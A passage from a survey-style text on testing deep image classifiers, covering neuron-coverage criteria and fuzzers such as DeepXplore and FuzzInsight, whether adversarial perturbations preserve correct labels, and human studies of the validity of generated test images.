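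The surprise score uses distances based on the category the network predicts. If a network mistakes a 6 for a 5 and its internal response closely resembles its responses to real 5s, the score will be low even though the output is wrong.

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) uses two further criteria of this kind. The first measures how far a test point lies from the average training point of its predicted category, adjusted for how widely that category's points spread in each direction (a Mahalanobis distance). The second, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), is the plain distance from each test input to the centre of the category it is supposed to belong to, averaged over the test inputs. Because LSCD uses this category instead of the predicted one, it requires a label for every test input, unlike the other criteria.

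### DeepXplore's joint search

DeepXplore combines coverage with disagreement between networks. It takes several networks that do the same job and looks for an input on which they disagree and which also activates a neuron that no earlier test has activated. Pei and colleagues express both aims in one function of the input:

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

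$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to category $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$. Raising the first term keeps most of the networks confident in category $c$. The second term pushes one network, $j$, away from $c$, and the third raises the output of the inactive neuron. The tester sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to balance the three. The search then works as follows:

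1. Take an unlabelled seed that all the networks place in the same category $c$, and choose one network $j$ at random.
2. Choose a neuron that no test has activated so far.
3. Calculate how the function changes with each value in the input, as a gradient attack does.
4. Restrict the change to something realistic. For photographs, DeepXplore can brighten or darken the whole image, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions, so that the app keeps working.
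5. Move the input a step in the permitted direction. If the networks now disagree, save the input and update the record of activated neurons. Otherwise go back to step 2.
6. Go on to another seed until coverage reaches the desired level.

No step uses a label. If the input has a single correct answer, disagreement between the networks shows that at least one of them is wrong.

With 2,000 seeds per run, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 such inputs for each of the 15 networks. Its tests also covered on average 34.4 per cent more neurons than the same number of random test images and 33.2 per cent more than adversarial examples. However, it reached 100 per cent neuron coverage in about seven seconds from nine seeds on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and in about 45 seconds from 35 seeds on ImageNet. (Both figures leave out the fully connected layers, whose neurons were sometimes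 very hard to activate.) Few people would consider an ImageNet classifier well tested after variants of 35 photographs. In *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues also list as a weakness of coverage criteria that a small number of inputs can be enough for full coverage.

Pei and colleagues also tested whether the coverage term helps by running the search on MNIST three times with it and three times without it. With the term, the search found 10 to 14 per cent fewer disagreements, and neuron coverage was little more than one percentage point higher. The generated images were more diverse, however, with a diversity score of 283 instead of 238 in the first run. They argue that this is the better result, since it is easy to produce many near-copies of one failure. But their diversity score is the average distance between the generated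 images and their seed, so a higher score shows that the images changed more and doesn't establish that the failures had different causes.

Developers need labels for the generated inputs when they use them to improve a network through training. DeepXplore gives each new input the category that most of the networks chose, so no person has to label it. Adding 100 such inputs to the training data of three digit classifiers improved their accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images. This labelling method relies on the majority usually being right, which is reasonable to assume for digit classifiers that are each about 98 or 99 per cent accurate.

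Pei and colleagues also used DeepXplore to find wrong labels. They relabelled 30 per cent of the 9s in a training set as 1s, trained one network on this set and another on the original, and generated images that the two classified differently. They then looked for the training images most similar to the generated ones, and found 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled images this way. Nobody had to inspect the generated images, but the method needed a second network trained on correct labels.

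### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing is an older technique from software testing, in which a program makes large numbers of altered inputs and keeps those that lead somewhere new. TensorFuzz, which Odena and colleagues published in 2019, brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. DeepHunter followed in the same year. Unlike DeepXplore, a fuzzer of this kind needs only one network and no gradients. Vekariya and colleagues built their own version on DeepHunter, and its loop has five steps:

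1. Fill a queue with seeds. The fuzzer runs the network on a labelled test set and keeps only the images whose output matches the label.
2. Select a seed from the queue and mutate it, for example by changing the brightness or adding fog, rain or blur.
3. Run the network on the mutant and check coverage. If the mutant increases it, the mutant joins the queue and can itself undergo further mutation. If not, the fuzzer discards it.
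4. Give a verdict. If the network's output differs from the seed's label, the fuzzer records the mutant as a failure, which Vekariya and colleagues call a corner case, and takes it out of the queue.
5. Repeat until the queue is empty or the fuzzer reaches a set number of rounds, 15,000 in their experiments.

The fuzzer uses labels in step 1 to choose the seeds and in step 4 to evaluate the mutants. Coverage only guides the search between these steps, though with LSCD, step 3 also uses the label.

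For seeds that pass the check in step 1, the label and the network's original output are the same, so step 4 tests only whether the output changes. The label matters because it keeps misclassified images out of the queue. The CIFAR-100 network in these experiments classified 74 per cent of the test images correctly, so step 1 excluded 2,600 of the 10,000. A fuzzer without labels would have to keep those images, and would count some changes from a wrong output to the correct one as failures.

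TensorFuzz and DeepHunter differ mainly in how they select the next seed. TensorFuzz picks at random from a small pool, which by default holds the five newest entries in the queue and one drawn from the whole queue. This means that at least five times out of six, it mutates an input it has just produced. DeepHunter gives each seed a high initial probability of selection and lowers that probability each time it mutates the seed, down to a fixed minimum. But it counts mutations separately for each mutant, so descendants of one original image can still take up much of the search.

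### Does higher coverage mean better testing?

The argument for coverage resembles the one for ordinary software. If different neurons respond to different features, then tests that activate more neurons exercise more of what the network has learned and should expose more of its mistakes. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier of cars and faces that mistakes a clown for a car because the neurons for "nose" and "red" rarely fire together. They also found that, in a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74 activated neurons on average, while images of two different digits shared 46. Activated neurons therefore carry information about the category. This supports the premise that different neurons respond to different features, but it does not show that activating more neurons finds more mistakes.

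The clown example also shows a gap in the argument, because neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time. If one test activates "nose" and another activates "red", both neurons count as covered even though the combination that causes the failure is still untested.

In early experiments, researchers added adversarial images to an equal number of ordinary test images, and coverage rose. This seemed to confirm that coverage correlates with failures, but Chen and colleagues point out that coverage may rise simply because the set is larger. They checked this on CIFAR-10, where 5,000 test images gave a *k*-multisection coverage of 58.53 per cent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83 per cent, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 64.50 per cent.

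They then repeated the comparison with test sets of equal size, using nine dataset-network pairs that covered images, driving and speech. For each pair and each type of attack, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, each set a random mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs, which is 1 if the set with more adversarial inputs always has higher coverage, −1 if it always has lower coverage, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

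For *k*-multisection coverage, the correlation with the share of adversarial inputs was at least moderate (0.4 or higher) in only one of 29 cases. It was weakly positive in six, not significant in nine and negative in 13. For one driving network it was −0.99, so test sets with a larger share of adversarial images almost always had lower coverage. Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the five structural criteria, with at least a moderate correlation in five cases and a negative one in three. Using the share of inputs that the network got wrong instead led to the same conclusions.

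Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, with at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine combinations. On MNIST the correlation was 0.91 or 0.92 for every attack. But these results depended on the limit $U$, which is meant to filter out inputs unrelated to the task. When Chen and colleagues lowered $U$ enough to cut off the most surprising tenth of the scores, the MNIST correlation for the fast gradient sign method fell from 0.91 to 0.08. For one CIFAR-10 network the correlation fell from 0.71 to −0.86. They found no guidance on how to choose $U$, so a tester has little reason to trust the higher figures.

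With only ordinary test inputs, no criterion reached even a moderate correlation with the share of errors, and in 45 of 61 cases there was no significant correlation. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because the share of errors varies little between random sets of ordinary inputs. The sets that mix in adversarial examples are a fairer test, although fuzzers mainly look for other kinds of failure. In both experiments, the researchers needed labels to count the errors and determine whether coverage tracks them.

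A more direct test compares a search that uses coverage with one that does not. Yan and colleagues made this comparison in work that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) revisit in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. Yan's group found that a coverage-driven method was less effective than a gradient-based one, both at uncovering defects and at making networks more robust. One would expect this if the gradient points towards errors, since a standard gradient attack raises the loss against the label, while neuron coverage rewards any unfamiliar activity inside the network.

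Defenders of coverage have responded with new criteria. One, called neural coverage, considers how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. Vekariya and colleagues report that later reviews found its value can fall when a tester adds inputs and can change with the order of the inputs, which makes it hard to interpret as a measure of how much testing has been done. Mutation testing measures fault detection more directly. Developers deliberately damage copies of a network and count how many the test set exposes. This is closer to what testers want to know, but it requires building and running many extra networks.

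### FuzzInsight's comparison of 84 configurations

FuzzInsight is the largest recent comparison of settings for this kind of fuzzing. Vekariya and colleagues combined seven coverage criteria with three ways of selecting seeds, and ran each of the 21 combinations on four image datasets: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-100. They developed the third selection method, Equalized Sampling, which allows at most 100 mutations of each original image and its descendants before moving on to the next original.

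On average, 77.58 per cent of the available seeds led to at least one corner case with Equalized Sampling, compared with 64.61 per cent with DeepHunter's method and 6.99 per cent with TensorFuzz's. The advantage over DeepHunter's method varied widely between datasets. On GTSRB the figures were 83.10 per cent for Equalized Sampling and 65.00 per cent for DeepHunter's method, but on SVHN both were about 48 per cent.

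Running time varied widely between the criteria. On an ordinary desktop computer, a run with LSCD took 128 minutes on average, and the likelihood-based and Mahalanobis versions of surprise coverage took 148 and 152 minutes. Neuron coverage took about 18.6 hours and *k*-multisection coverage more than two days. The gap was wider for larger networks. On CIFAR-100, LSCD took about two hours, but *k*-multisection coverage took six and a half days because the fuzzer had to track 1,500 sections for every neuron.

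The extra time improved the results very little. Runs guided by different criteria usually ended within about 5 per cent of one another, whichever criterion the researchers used to measure the result. On CIFAR-100, the run guided by LSCD even reached a higher *k*-multisection coverage (79.83 per cent) than the run guided by *k*-multisection coverage (75.83 per cent).

Their results are also evidence against using coverage to measure failures. On SVHN, the original test images reached 68.6 per cent likelihood-based surprise coverage, and the network classified nearly 93 per cent of them correctly. The corner-case sets reached only 50 to 57 per cent. Neuron coverage was higher on the corner cases, at 76 to 81 per cent, than on the original images, at 57 per cent, so a tester could not tell from the coverage figures alone which set contained the failures.

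Finally, Vekariya and colleagues retrained the networks on corner cases found with one criterion and tested them on corner cases found with the others. Averaged over the criteria, accuracy rose by 77.53 percentage points:

| Dataset | Seeds | Corner cases | Accuracy on corner cases before (%) | After retraining (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9,860 | 163,327 | 2.66 | 89.44 | 86.78 |
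| SVHN | 24,166 | 261,509 | 7.12 | 68.63 | 61.51 |
| GTSRB | 12,593 | 190,984 | 1.13 | 77.94 | 76.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7,400 | 923,289 | 0.39 | 85.44 | 85.05 |

The gain is so large partly because the fuzzer selects images that the original network gets wrong, so accuracy starts close to zero. The test images also come from the same pool of seeds and the same kinds of mutation as the retraining images. The networks clearly learned to handle this sort of fog and blur, but the 77-point gain is weak evidence of how much better they would do on new photographs.

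Accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points on average, which Vekariya and colleagues take as a sign that retraining did no harm. The seeds came from this test set, so the networks had trained on altered, labelled copies of images they already classified correctly, and were less likely to start misclassifying those images. The test set was therefore not the independent benchmark that Vekariya and colleagues describe, even though they did not retrain on the original images. The improvement of more than 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 is more convincing because it required correct answers on images that the original network had misclassified, and those images were never seeds.

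The gains varied little with the coverage criterion but a lot with the method of selecting seeds. On CIFAR-100, Equalized Sampling gave an average gain of 84.05 points, 6.65 more than DeepHunter's method and 60.10 more than TensorFuzz's. Retraining on the narrow set of images from TensorFuzz's method also lowered accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test images by 42.77 points. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that coverage works only when combined with good seed selection. But the gains could also come mostly from mutating many different images, with coverage adding little. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because all 84 configurations used a coverage criterion.

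Every result about failures in the study depends on the labels of the original images, which also serve as the correct answers in retraining and in the final accuracy scores. These uses of the labels are valid only if a mutant has the same correct answer as its seed. That is plausible for one example in the study, a house number 6 that the network classified as a 5 after a change in contrast, because people can still read it easily. But the researchers deliberately set no strict limit on the size of the changes, since fog or blur alters a whole image. If fog hides a traffic sign completely, the fuzzer still records a corner case, and retraining trains the network to identify a particular sign in a grey picture. Such images can also raise coverage, because they push neurons to unusual values.

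Vekariya and colleagues state that their replication package contains a report on the validity of sampled corner cases, but their paper does not say what share of the images are valid. An early README for the code, tum-i4's *FuzzInsight*, covers only three of the four datasets. It explains how to run the fuzzer and download the images but does not mention validity. Without the share of valid images, readers cannot tell how many of the 1.5 million corner cases are mistakes by the network.

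A wrong label on a seed would also carry over to its corner cases, and on CIFAR-100 the fuzzer produced about 125 of these per seed. If the network predicts the same wrong label, the seed passes the check in step 1. Retraining then teaches the network the wrong answer for every mutant it had classified correctly.

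## When a small perturbation changes the correct answer

A fuzzer that adds fog to a photograph may change it by any amount. An adversarial attack must stay within a limit $\varepsilon$, and testers rely on this limit when they give the perturbed image $x'$ the label of its seed $x$. They assume that

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; O(x') = O(x) = y$$

This combines the claim that the recorded label was right, $O(x) = y$, with the claim that the perturbation did not change the correct answer, $O(x') = O(x)$. The second claim has the same form as the definition of stability, with people's answers in place of the network's, so researchers can test it by showing people perturbed images.

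### Pixel distance and meaning

Handwritten 3s and 5s differ mainly in one stroke near the top. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 from MNIST into a 5 by changing only 20 of its 784 pixels. Changing the same number of pixels at random would usually leave a readable 3 with some specks on it.

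Other norms have the same problem. Replacing the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an $L_2$ distance of 19, but random noise of the same size is invisible. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels almost white, which is close to the largest possible $L_\infty$ distance, even though the digit is still the same.

A better distance would place every image with the same correct answer as $x$ closer to $x$ than any image with a different answer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With this distance and one labelled example of each category, a tester could classify any new image correctly without the network, by copying the label of the nearest example.

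### Too sensitive or too invariant

Suppose that a network classifies a seed correctly and someone then perturbs the seed. The correct answer may or may not change, and so may the output:

| | Correct answer stays the same | Correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays the same | Network is right; test counts a success | Network is too invariant; test counts a success |
| Output changes | Network is too sensitive; test counts a failure | Network may be right; test counts a failure |

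Standard attacks test for excessive sensitivity. Tramèr and colleagues studied excessive invariance, in which a person would give the perturbed image a new label but the network keeps the old one. Robust accuracy compares every output with the original label $y$, so it scores the cases in the right-hand column of the table incorrectly or, at best, correctly by coincidence.

Training at a large $\varepsilon$ can reward excessive invariance. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a given seed's correct answer. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*$, the allowed perturbations include one that turns the 3 into a 5. A network that correctly answers "5" there has a high loss against the label "3", so adversarial training teaches it to answer "3". An $\varepsilon$ smaller than $\varepsilon^*$ keeps the labels correct, but the network may still fail on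 larger changes that don't matter to people, such as the one-pixel shift. When the distance does not match people's judgement, no choice of $\varepsilon$ rules out both errors.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST contains only centred, cleaned-up digits and probably no images like the altered 3. Within MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, though it is a poor one in general. The clue still works after $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.4 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1). A network can score well on both clean and robust accuracy by relying on clues like this.

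### Forty people relabel perturbed digits

To measure excessive invariance, Tramèr and colleagues needed perturbed images whose correct answer had changed. For each of 100 random MNIST test digits, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the original to bring it closer to that image, within a set limit. The program did not use the networks under test. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

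Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70 per cent of the raters agreed on the same new digit. The raters were reliable, since all agreed on the label for 98 of 100 unmodified digits.

The table gives the share of automatically perturbed images whose labels people changed. The last two columns cover only the images with changed labels and show how often two networks predicted the new label.

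| Perturbation | Label changed (%) | Ordinary network agrees (%) | Adversarially trained network agrees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (26 on average when the label changed) | 55 | 80 | 56 |
| $L_\infty$ up to 0.3 | 21 | 33 | 0 |
| $L_\infty$ up to 0.4 | 37 | 51 | 16 |

The developers of the second network trained it for $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.3, so only the middle row is within its intended limit. In that row, it never gave the new label. The sets of images are small, but the other robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one on all three kinds of perturbation. When the researchers trained their own networks with limits between 0 and 0.4, larger limits led to less agreement with people, and even limits below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat.

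A proof of robustness does not help when a perturbation changes the correct answer. One network came with a proof that it would return the recorded label on at least 87 per cent of MNIST test images for every $L_\infty$ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically perturbed images at that limit, it returned the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On the 50 hand-edited images, 88 per cent of which people labelled differently from the original, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the wrong answer for many of these images.

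The limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual limit for colour photographs, which is 8/255, or 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand such large perturbations. Their experiments show that excessive invariance is real, but don't measure how common it is for photographs at the usual limit.

### Oracle-invariant and oracle-sensitive perturbations

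Whether an image reveals excessive invariance depends on the network, but Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, propose terms that depend only on the image and the limit. They call a perturbed image within the limit oracle-invariant if a person would give it the same label as the seed, and oracle-sensitive otherwise. They treat all perturbations of CIFAR-10 images up to 8/255 as oracle-invariant and those up to 16/255 as a mixture. They write that many perturbations at 32/255 change the label. They support these ranges with example images but do not count how many labels people would change.

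In one of their examples, a frog perturbed by up to 16/255 looks partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "frog". Doubling the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the clean accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 81.12 to 64.93 per cent. With TRADES, the network trained at 16/255 was less robust to perturbations of that size than the one trained at 8/255 (10.10 per cent against 19.27 per cent). Conflicting labels would explain these results, but larger perturbations are also harder to learn, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

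Addepalli and colleagues' training method handles the two kinds of image differently. For oracle-sensitive images, it moves the target partway from the seed's label towards the network's prediction for a more strongly perturbed copy. They use this prediction in place of a person's label because strong attacks on a robust network tend to produce images that really do look like another category.

### How many CIFAR-10 labels stop fitting at 8/255

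Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) made the best measurement at the usual perturbation limit in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which has a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent, and asked why no model had come closer to 100 per cent.

First they estimated how far more computing could take the current approach. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

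$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches $E$. For synthetic images as good as real ones, they estimated $E$ at 0.48. They also found that accuracy under attack was close to $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, which gives about 90 per cent when the loss $L$ is 0.48.

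They extrapolated this plateau far beyond any network they trained. For one of the best image generators they used, they estimated $E = 0.56$, which the same conversion turns into about 84 per cent. A second version of the formula gives $E = 0.52$ for perfect data, or about 87 per cent. They calculated that reaching their estimated human level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

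Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether the labels still fitted the images. From a test set of 10,000 images, AutoAttack had produced 2,629 that their network misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the unperturbed versions. They called a perturbed image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the recorded label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 were valid and 727 were invalid.

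The estimate that about 10 per cent of labels no longer fit comes from a different calculation. The researchers assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, then added the average number that the three people got right among the other 2,629. This gives an average human accuracy of 90.46 per cent, or an error of about 9.5 per cent.

Invalid images can therefore account for only part of the network's 26.29 points of error. The 727 images make up 7.27 points, or 28 per cent of the error. Using the average human error instead gives 9.54 points, or 36 per cent. By the researchers' rule, the recorded label still fits in the remaining 19 points, and the network is wrong. Removing the invalid images from the test raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49 per cent.

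Even the smaller share is not entirely due to the attack. The average person labelled about 64 per cent of the perturbed images correctly, which the researchers report was 25 per cent lower than for the unperturbed versions. Accuracy on the unperturbed versions was therefore about 85 per cent if they mean a relative drop, or 89 per cent if they mean percentage points. Either way, people disagreed with the recorded label on more than one in ten unperturbed images. Some of these images were probably blurry or mislabelled from the start, and the perturbation seems to account for about six of the 9.5 points.

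The study could also have missed errors of the opposite kind, because the raters never looked at perturbed versions of the 7,371 images on which the attack failed. If an allowed perturbation changed the correct answer for one of these images and the network kept its output, the network was too invariant, but the study counted this as a success. There were also only three raters, all from the team that was looking for an explanation of the plateau. I trust the order of magnitude more than the close match between the two figures of 90 per cent.

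Still, the researchers call 39 per cent of the invalid images deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer. One image of a horse, for instance, had come to look like a dog. Robust accuracy counts the network's answer as a failure even in these cases.

### Are small limits safe?

One reply is that the usual perturbation limits are too small to turn one category into another. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the $L_\infty$ distance between each image and the nearest one with a different label in four datasets. Apart from a handful of noisy or duplicate images, every distance was more than twice the usual limit. In SVHN, with three bad examples removed, the smallest distance between training images with different labels was 0.094, and the limit is 0.031. A classifier can therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust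 on these datasets.

But as *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out, this only compares images already in a dataset. A perturbation can make a horse look like a dog without reproducing an existing photograph of a dog. The deceptive images of Bartoldson and colleagues are within 8/255 of their seeds, even though CIFAR-10 is one of the datasets with well-separated categories.

A better defence of small perturbation limits is that the risk of changing the correct label depends on the network used to make the perturbation. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small perturbations made with adversarially trained networks could strongly change the category people saw, while those made with ordinary networks could not. The experiments mainly used $L_2$ perturbations and one architecture. A plausible explanation is that faint patterns that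 people ignore can fool an ordinary network, but fooling a robust one requires changing something more like the object's shape. Copying the seed's label is then fairly safe when testing ordinary networks, but becomes less safe as networks become more robust.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives an example at 8/255 on CIFAR-100. Fort attacked a defence he had helped develop and showed two of the successful images to a lecture audience. Choosing from a short list of categories, the audience mostly agreed with the network that the image labelled "house" showed a road and the one labelled "sea" showed a mountain. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it is consistent with the larger study.

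Fort's note also shows that an attack can exceed its stated perturbation limit. Other researchers had reported reducing the same defence's robustness to almost zero. They later confirmed that their code had mistakenly started each round from the previous round's perturbed image instead of the original, so up to 20 changes of 8/255 could add up to 160/255.

### Whether robust networks agree with people

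If robust networks categorized images as people do, testers could use a robust network's output in place of a new human label. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using four robust ImageNet classifiers. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 images to which two of the classifiers assigned different categories with high confidence, without limiting how far the images could be from any seed. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each image.

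The four classifiers matched people's choices in 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of cases, while the majority choice among the other participants matched a person's choice in 85.0 to 86.8 per cent. The classifiers' average had to be 50 per cent, because whenever two of them disagreed and a person had to pick one of their two answers, exactly one classifier matched. None of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. A robust network's label is therefore a poor substitute for a human's, at least on images chosen to be difficult.

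Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, looked for invariance at much larger distances. His attack lowers the loss on the original label while keeping the perturbation above a minimum size, so the network keeps its answer as the object turns into coloured noise. On CIFAR-10, with $L_2$ perturbations of about 16 (the usual limit is 0.5), the attacked network still gave the original label for every image. A second network, which stood in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5 per cent. A pilot study with only five people pointed the same way. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. The altered images no longer belong to any category, so this error differs from calling a 5 a 3, but robust accuracy does not detect either one.

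### Attacks that try to preserve the label

Addepalli and colleagues also tried to make attacks that leave the correct answer unchanged. Their attack raises the usual loss minus a penalty based on LPIPS, a measure that compares a network's internal responses to two images and tends to match people's judgements of similarity. LPIPS could distinguish oracle-invariant images from oracle-sensitive ones when it was built on an adversarially trained network, but not when it was built on an ordinary one. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, more cautiously treats a low LPIPS score as evidence of less measured distortion, but not as proof that people cannot see the change.

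Other researchers have dropped the pixel limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses attacks such as laying geometric masks over an image, and prioritises keeping the object recognisable over staying close to the original image. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) uses an image generator to make adversarial examples meant to fit a stated description. It describes two standard similarity scores for its 3D objects as "not excellent" but claims that the objects look natural and fit the description. That claim is a judgement about $O(x')$, which required someone to look at the objects.

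Bartoldson and colleagues recommend having people identify the invalid images and removing them from the benchmark. Human review is more reliable than a similarity score, but the list of invalid images would need updating, because an attack on a different network produces different images.

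## Inputs further from the data: validity and preserved labels

The attacks and fuzzers described so far alter the pixels of an existing image, so their tests stay close to that image. A deployed network also receives inputs unlike anything in its test set. Researchers have written generators that produce some of these inputs by redrawing the object in an image. The tests become more varied, but the further an image is from its seed, the less reason a tester has to copy the seed's label.

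### Searching the latent space of a generative model

A generative model is a network trained to produce images that resemble its training data. It builds each image from a latent vector, a list of numbers that is usually much shorter than the list of colour values in the image. BigGAN, which makes ImageNet-style photographs, uses 128 numbers, while a typical ImageNet classifier takes in about 150,000 colour values. A small change to the latent vector can alter an object's shape, pose or colour, and the result often still looks like a photograph.

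Test generators use three main kinds of generative model:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that makes images from random vectors and a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. The two train against each other.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in small steps. It can then turn pure noise into a picture that fits a text prompt.

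Sinvad (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) adds a random number to one element of the latent vector and searches for images that the classifier is likely to misclassify. Feature Perturbations, by Dunn and colleagues, instead changes the outputs of the generative model's first layers, which represent high-level features of the image.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built one search that works with all three kinds of model:

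1. Make a first image that should show category $c$. If the classifier under test does not return $c$, discard it.
2. Make 25 variants of its latent vector $z$ by adding random noise $\epsilon$ of size $\delta$, so that $z' = z + \delta\epsilon$.
3. Turn each variant into an image $x$, run the classifier, and calculate the score $p_c(x) - \max_{i \ne c} p_i(x)$, where $p_i(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to category $i$.
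4. If any score is below zero, the classifier now prefers another category. Save that image as a failure and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the ten variants with the lowest scores, combine and mutate them to make new ones, and return to step 3. If the best score has not changed, double $\delta$. Give up after 250 rounds.

Suppose the expected category is "5" and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.90, with 0.06 for "6". The score is 0.84. If a later variant gets 0.45 for "5" and 0.50 for "6", the score is −0.05 and the search reports a failure.

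With the VAE, the search starts from a real test image and uses its recorded label as the expected label. With the GAN, the expected label is the category the tester requested, and with the diffusion model it is the category named in the prompt. For the GAN and the diffusion model, nobody has looked at the first image, so the only check that it shows the right category is step 1, which relies on the classifier under test. Step 1 also discards any first image that the generator drew correctly but the classifier got wrong, even though that is a real failure of the classifier.

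The score creates another problem because the search lowers the classifier's confidence in "5", and if the classifier is good, an effective way to do that is to make the image look less like a 5. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) cite an earlier experiment of theirs that fits this explanation. Images generated to fool a high-quality network were more likely to be unrecognisable to people than images generated to fool a low-quality one.

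### Editing a drawing or a simulated scene

DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella published in 2020, creates test inputs without a generative model. For handwritten digits, it converts the pixels into a vector drawing, which describes the strokes as curves with control points. It then moves the control points and turns the drawing back into pixels. The result is still made of pen strokes, which helps keep it realistic. Its expected label is the seed's, on the assumption that small movements don't turn one digit into another. But moving a few points can close the gaps in a 3 and produce an 8.

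This approach needs a good structured description of the input. Riccio and Tonella reused their digit drawings for house numbers but found no effective equivalent for ImageNet photographs.

A simulator starts from a structured description too. The tester changes the parameters of a scene, such as the bends in a road or the weather, and the simulator renders a new image. The expected output comes from the new description, not from a seed input, so even a large change to the scene does not make the label outdated.

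However, the label describes the scene, and thick fog may hide the object in the picture the network receives, as it can in a fuzzer's images. The pictures may also differ from those of a real camera, so a failure in the simulator might not occur on a road. Attaoui and Pastore also found that many simulators cannot supply the kind of label a new task needs.

### Validity, realism and label preservation

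Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is realistic but not a valid input for a classifier of animal pictures. A digitally altered picture of a dog may look very unnatural and still be valid, because people can see that it shows a dog.

A valid, realistic image can also have the wrong expected label. Sinvad turned a house number 5 into an image that people read as a 1. If the classifier returns "1", it is right, but the test counts a failure because the expected label is still "5".

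A reported failure is reliable only if the image is valid and its original label still applies. Realism matters when a tester asks whether such an image is likely to occur in use.

### People check 1,080 generated images

Riccio and Tonella measured validity and label preservation for five generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. DLFuzz resembles DeepXplore but needs only one network and adds faint noise to the pixels. The researchers modified DeepXplore to look for errors in a single network instead of disagreements between several.

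Each generator produced 100 MNIST images and 100 SVHN (house-number) images that had the expected label "5" but that a classifier labelled differently. Each generator except DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet images with the expected label "pizza".

The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site and had two of them label each image. For the digits, people could choose any digit from 0 to 9 or answer that the image showed none. For ImageNet, they could choose the expected category, the classifier's output, another object or no object. The researchers accepted only workers who had an approval rate above 95 per cent and passed a check with an obvious image. The researchers dropped any image that one person found valid and the other did not.

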